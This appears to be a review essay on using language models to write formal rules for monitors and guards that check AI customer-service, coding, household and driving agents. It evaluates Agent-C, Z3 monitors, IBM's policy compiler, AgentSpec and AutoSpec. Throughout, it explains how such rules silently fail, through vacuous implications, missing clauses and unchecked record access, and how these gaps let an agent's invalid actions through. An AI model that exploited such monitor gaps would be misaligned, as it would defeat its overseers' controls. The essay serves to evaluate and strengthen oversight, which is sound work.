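Claude's rule is also much longer, with six additional conditions. Each one requires the agent to have opened the customer's record before making a particular kind of change, such as cancelling an order or changing its address. Kamath and colleagues call these checks extraneous because the rules for other tools already cover them. As printed, they also do almost nothing, because "or" joins them:

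(A₁ ⇒ B₁) ∨ (A₂ ⇒ B₂) ∨ … ∨ (A₆ ⇒ B₆)

Here each A is a kind of change and each B is the required earlier lookup. An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent cancels an order without opening the record, the condition about cancellations fails, but the condition about address changes holds because the agent changed no address, and one true condition is enough to satisfy this part of the rule. An agent would break it only by making all six kinds of change in one conversation, each at least once without the lookup. A hurried reviewer could easily mistake the longer rule for the stricter one.

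Customers in the ordinary tasks ask about their own accounts, so those tasks could hardly reveal whether the rules fail to link the customer to the record. Kamath and colleagues' adversarial tasks are better suited to this. In one, a customer gives her real email address and then asks to return a laptop from someone else's order. But they report results for Claude's rules only on the ordinary retail tasks, with one small model as the agent, and not on the adversarial tasks or the more complex airline policy.

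Claude also had a lot of help from the prompt, which contained an expert's finished rule for cancelling an order, advice on the notation, and 11 ready-made functions for reading the database. One function returns the owner of an order, and another tests whether a refund would go to the original payment method. An expert had already decided which facts the rules might need and how to look them up, and Claude had to combine them. For a fairly simple policy, it did this well enough that honest customers got the same service.

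### Four attempts at one airline policy

Winston and colleagues tried to encode the airline policy for their Z3 monitor automatically, but gave up on doing so without human involvement. Their first attempt used an existing framework, Proof of Thought, in which a language model directly writes code for the solver. The code often contained syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules, and the approach consistently failed on realistic policies.

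In the second attempt, the model received Z3's error messages and used them to repair its code. The resulting 50 to 60 lines ran, but they left out many essential constraints from the 1,242-word policy. Error messages only report faults in lines that exist, so once the code ran, the model got no feedback about what was missing.

The third attempt used the Automated Reasoning tool in Amazon's Bedrock service, which produced about 600 lines. A language model acting as judge estimated that these lines covered about 95% of the policy. Many of the rules were still too weak. For example, the rule about cancelling within a day covered its clause of the policy but didn't enforce it.

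Let B mean "the customer booked within the past 24 hours" and C mean "cancellation is permitted". The tool encoded the clause as

B ⇒ C

When the agent proposes a cancellation, the monitor adds the facts of the case, asserts C, and uses Z3 to check whether these can all be true together with the rule. For a booking made three days ago, B is false, so the implication is true, Z3 finds no contradiction, and the monitor allows the cancellation. The rule can never block a cancellation, because asserting C makes the implication true no matter when the booking was made.

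People read "you can cancel within 24 hours" as "and not later, unless another clause says so". A solver needs the second half in writing. Adding C ⇒ B would be too strict, because the policy has other grounds for cancellation. The rule has to list them all:

C ⇒ (B ∨ airline cancelled the flight ∨ business class ∨ insured)

This is much harder to write than a translation of one sentence, because the translator has to be sure they have found every ground in the document.

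For the final version, Winston and colleagues gave the Bedrock tool further instructions on making constraints tight, then reviewed and corrected its output by hand, defining missing variables, converting timestamps and simplifying declarations. They also ran the benchmark to find and repair implications that let bad calls through. Their results with the monitor, including the fall in invalid calls to 29%, therefore come from rules partly tuned on the same benchmark. They report no monitor results for the three earlier versions, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would remain with a fully automatic encoding.

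Part of the problem is that the monitor, by default, allows whatever the rules don't exclude. A monitor that blocked every cancellation unless a rule permitted it would have handled the sentence about 24 hours correctly. Missing clauses would then have produced wrongful refusals instead of wrongful cancellations. Blocking by default seems safer when a language model writes the rules and the action is hard to reverse.

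### IBM's policy compiler

The best evidence that some of the gain lasts under full automation comes from IBM, because the runs were graded by the benchmark's own standard, not by the generated rules. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a policy document into guards, Python functions that run just before the agent uses a tool.

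A language model picks out the policy passages that govern each tool and makes up examples of requests that obey or violate them. It then turns the examples into software tests and writes a guard for each tool, revising the guard's code until the code passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. When the agent proposes a call, the guard can read the call's inputs, the conversation and the database. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and returns an explanation.

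The researchers ran 22 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench ten times each. In all 22, the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The single-attempt success rate rose from 45.0% without guards to 68.5% with them, and the number of tasks that succeeded in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the policy again before every action raised that number only to 6, so the guards did more than remind the agent of the rules.

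The choice of tasks favours strict guards, though, because refusing too much does little harm when the customer's request is forbidden. A strict guard could have blocked legitimate requests in the other 28 airline tasks, but Zwerdling and colleagues give no results for those.

Their separate tests of the guards suggest that this would have happened. The researchers wrote 61 tests by hand for the six tools that change the database. The fully automatic guards passed 75% on average, and the worst passed 54%. The guards failed more often on permitted actions than on forbidden ones, so a company would hear about most of these errors from its customers. The researchers attribute the difference to invented code that kept a guard from finishing its check.

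Missing passages are harder to notice. If the model overlooks a passage, it writes neither a guard nor a test for it, so the code can pass every generated test while leaving the clause out. When the researchers matched the policy to the tools by hand, the guards passed 82% of the tests, so errors in writing the code accounted for 18 percentage points of failure and errors in reading the policy for another 7. GPT-4o, which did the automatic matching, found 77% of the relevant passages. Its accuracy fell further when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document, like those a real company manual might contain.

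Zwerdling and colleagues similarly say that reviewers can delete a wrong passage more easily than they can spot a missing one. Their system therefore has an optional review screen that marks policy sentences that no rule covers. The fully automatic version in the experiment ran without this review.

### When the norm names an open category

Customer-service rules mostly refer to fields in a database, but many safety norms use broad categories, such as "sensitive files" or "objects that must not be heated". In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), who developed the AgentSpec monitor, had OpenAI's o1 write rules of this kind for three types of agent. Each prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules with their code. For the code-running and housework agents, the prompt also included a tenth of the dangerous scenarios, and the researchers tested the rules on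 the rest.

The machine-written rules stopped 87.26% of the unseen risky cases for the code agent. Some failures came from rules that were too specific to the examples. For instance, a rule against deleting important configuration files might cover only the files and folders named in the examples, and let the agent delete others just as important.

The household results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe 95.56% both as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and as precision, the share of alarms that are justified. They report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the rules catch, as 70.96%. If the figures are precision and recall, the rules would stop 71 of 100 dangerous plans and miss 29, with about 3 false alarms. If 95.56% is the share stopped, they would miss only 4 or 5. Anyone considering these rules for a real kitchen would be safer assuming that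 they catch about 71% of dangerous plans.

The errors included rules that were too lenient or too strict. One rule meant to prevent unsafe heating did not cover a kettle full of wine. Another, based on a vague guideline about pouring liquids, banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The researchers had written the ten guidelines by summarizing the dataset, so o1 started from norms that people had already chosen and put into words.

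For driving, o1 wrote rules from traffic laws without example scenarios, and its rules prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios. In two of the three failures, the car entered a junction on a yellow or red light because the rule didn't specify the right response to the signal. In the third, o1's rule applied the law's 30 km/h limit for fog or rain only in the fast lane.

One of the successes is also doubtful. o1's rule for preventing collisions makes the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle comes within five metres. The expert's rule adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking once a vehicle is within ten metres. Both rules passed the test, which presumably had no car close behind.

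The table compares the expert's version with the machine's where the researchers tested both.

| System and task | With the expert's version | With the machine's version | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, retail | 100% conformance, 42.1% safe success | Same | One finished rule, 11 database functions |
| IBM guards, airline | 82% of guard tests passed (passages matched by researchers) | 75% passed | Tool descriptions, prompts refined by hand |
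| AgentSpec, code | Over 90% of risky cases stopped | 87.3% stopped | Three sample rules, 75 example scenarios |
| AgentSpec, household | All hazardous tasks stopped | 95.6% or 71.0% stopped | Ten guidelines, three sample rules, 25 example scenarios |
| AgentSpec, driving | 8 of 8 scenarios passed | 5 of 8 passed | Choice of laws, three sample rules |

In these tests, rules written by a language model kept most of the benefit. Driving was the clear exception, although eight scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate. The IBM row measures the quality of the guards, not the agent's behaviour. Both of its columns depend on code that a language model wrote, so the row shows only the loss from automatic matching.

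### Revising an expert's rules from experience

Expert rules aren't perfect either, and a program can help improve them. The system in *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with an expert's AgentSpec rules and runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules misclassify, and a logic-learning program then looks for the simplest combination of conditions that separates the missed dangers from the false alarms. AutoSpec uses the result to add or remove a condition, an exception or a branch, and keeps the edit if the rules then classify the labelled runs better.

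In the paper's example, a rule flags every network call, including those of nine harmless scripts that use a package manager to fetch software. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule still misses a script that reads credentials and sends them to an outside computer by another method, so AutoSpec adds a branch for that case. The final rule is:

(network call ∧ ¬package manager) ∨ (reads credentials ∧ contacts outside host)

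The exception removes nine false alarms, but it can also let through harmful software that an attacker distributes through a package manager. If nobody has labelled a run where this happens, AutoSpec has no basis for rejecting the exception.

The experts' starting rules made opposite errors in the two domains Ma and colleagues tested. For code, they caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but also flagged 31 safe ones. For household robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. AgentSpec had reported that its hand-written rules stopped every hazardous household task. Ma and colleagues used the same benchmark, SafeAgentBench, but recorded and labelled their own runs. An expert's rules can evidently seem complete on the cases the expert had in mind but miss most unsafe runs in other cases.

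To combine missed dangers and false alarms in one score, the researchers use F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and was tested on the other 30%, F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for household tasks. In the household test, recall was 0.889 and precision was 0.800, so the rules missed one unsafe run in nine, and one alarm in five was false. The headline scores of 0.98 and 0.93 are less reliable. The household score covers all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, so it evidently includes runs that AutoSpec had used to revise the rules.

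The code results may also be too favorable because of how the researchers obtained the safe runs. They had a language model write harmless scripts that resembled the dangerous ones but avoided triggering the security conditions from which AutoSpec builds its rules. In a real company, harmless scripts would sometimes trigger those conditions.

AutoSpec reduces the work of rewriting rules, but people still have to supply the first rules, the labels (291 in this study), and a library of 16 to 24 conditions for each domain. The study also doesn't test whether a language model can write rules, because the revised rules come from the logic-learning program and a fixed set of edits.

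### Would a reviewer notice a weak rule?

Human review is the usual remedy for bad machine-written rules, and people do seem to like rules they can read. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners, each with more than a year's experience of machine-learning systems, to compare AutoSpec's rules with a language-model classifier's explanations on four runs and rate both methods from 1 to 5. AutoSpec scored 4.97 for ease of understanding, against 3.45 for the classifier, 4.83 against 2.73 for ease of modification, and 4.80 against 2.77 for trust.

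The participants saw the correct label for each run before they gave their ratings. The study therefore measured how well people understood a rule when they already knew the right answer, not whether they could find a mistake in it. High trust in a rule is an advantage only if the rule is correct. Claude's rule for opening customer records is quite readable, and its developers considered it correct.

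VeriPlan lets people plan everyday tasks with a language model and translates their rules for a model checker. In Lee and colleagues' evaluation with 12 participants, it improved the perceived quality and usability of the language model's planning, and users' satisfaction. But users may be satisfied with a plan that passed a check against a faulty rule.

VeriPlan's list of broken rules helps only when a translated rule is too strict. If the rule is too weak, the list is empty, and the user would have to notice the problem in the plan, which the checker was supposed to do.

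### Which rules lose protection unnoticed?

Automated rule-writing looks most reliable when a rule tests one recorded fact, such as whether an order is still pending, and an expert has already written the function that reads that fact. An error in such a rule usually shows up soon. If the model writes "delivered" instead of "pending", the monitor blocks every normal cancellation on the first day.

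Permissions are riskier because people often read an unwritten prohibition into them, as in the 24-hour clause. Rules that connect two things are also riskier, such as a rule that the agent may open only the record of the customer who was identified. If the model leaves out the connection, the rule still looks sensible and works for every honest customer. The model can also narrow broad categories and conditions that apply everywhere, such as a speed limit in fog, to the cases it happened to include.

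The usual measures don't reveal these losses and can make them look like improvements. Weakening or removing a rule can never lower conformance on the same runs, so a company that scores its agent with the weaker rules will see its conformance score stay the same or rise. Task success may rise too, because the monitor blocks less.

A solver can automatically find the worst cases, which are rules that never block the action. For each rule, a developer can use Z3 to look for a set of facts under which the rule would block the action. For B ⇒ C, none exists, so the rule does nothing. This test takes little effort and would have caught the Bedrock encoding before anyone ran the benchmark.

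It would not catch the gap in Claude's rule for customer records, which blocks an agent that has identified nobody but not one that identifies one customer and opens another's record. Finding that gap requires a specific example of the violation and a check that the monitor blocks it. IBM's system generates such examples for every passage it finds, but the model that writes them uses the same reading of the policy that the guard is based on. Someone who has not seen the encoded rules should therefore write at least some of the violations from the original policy.
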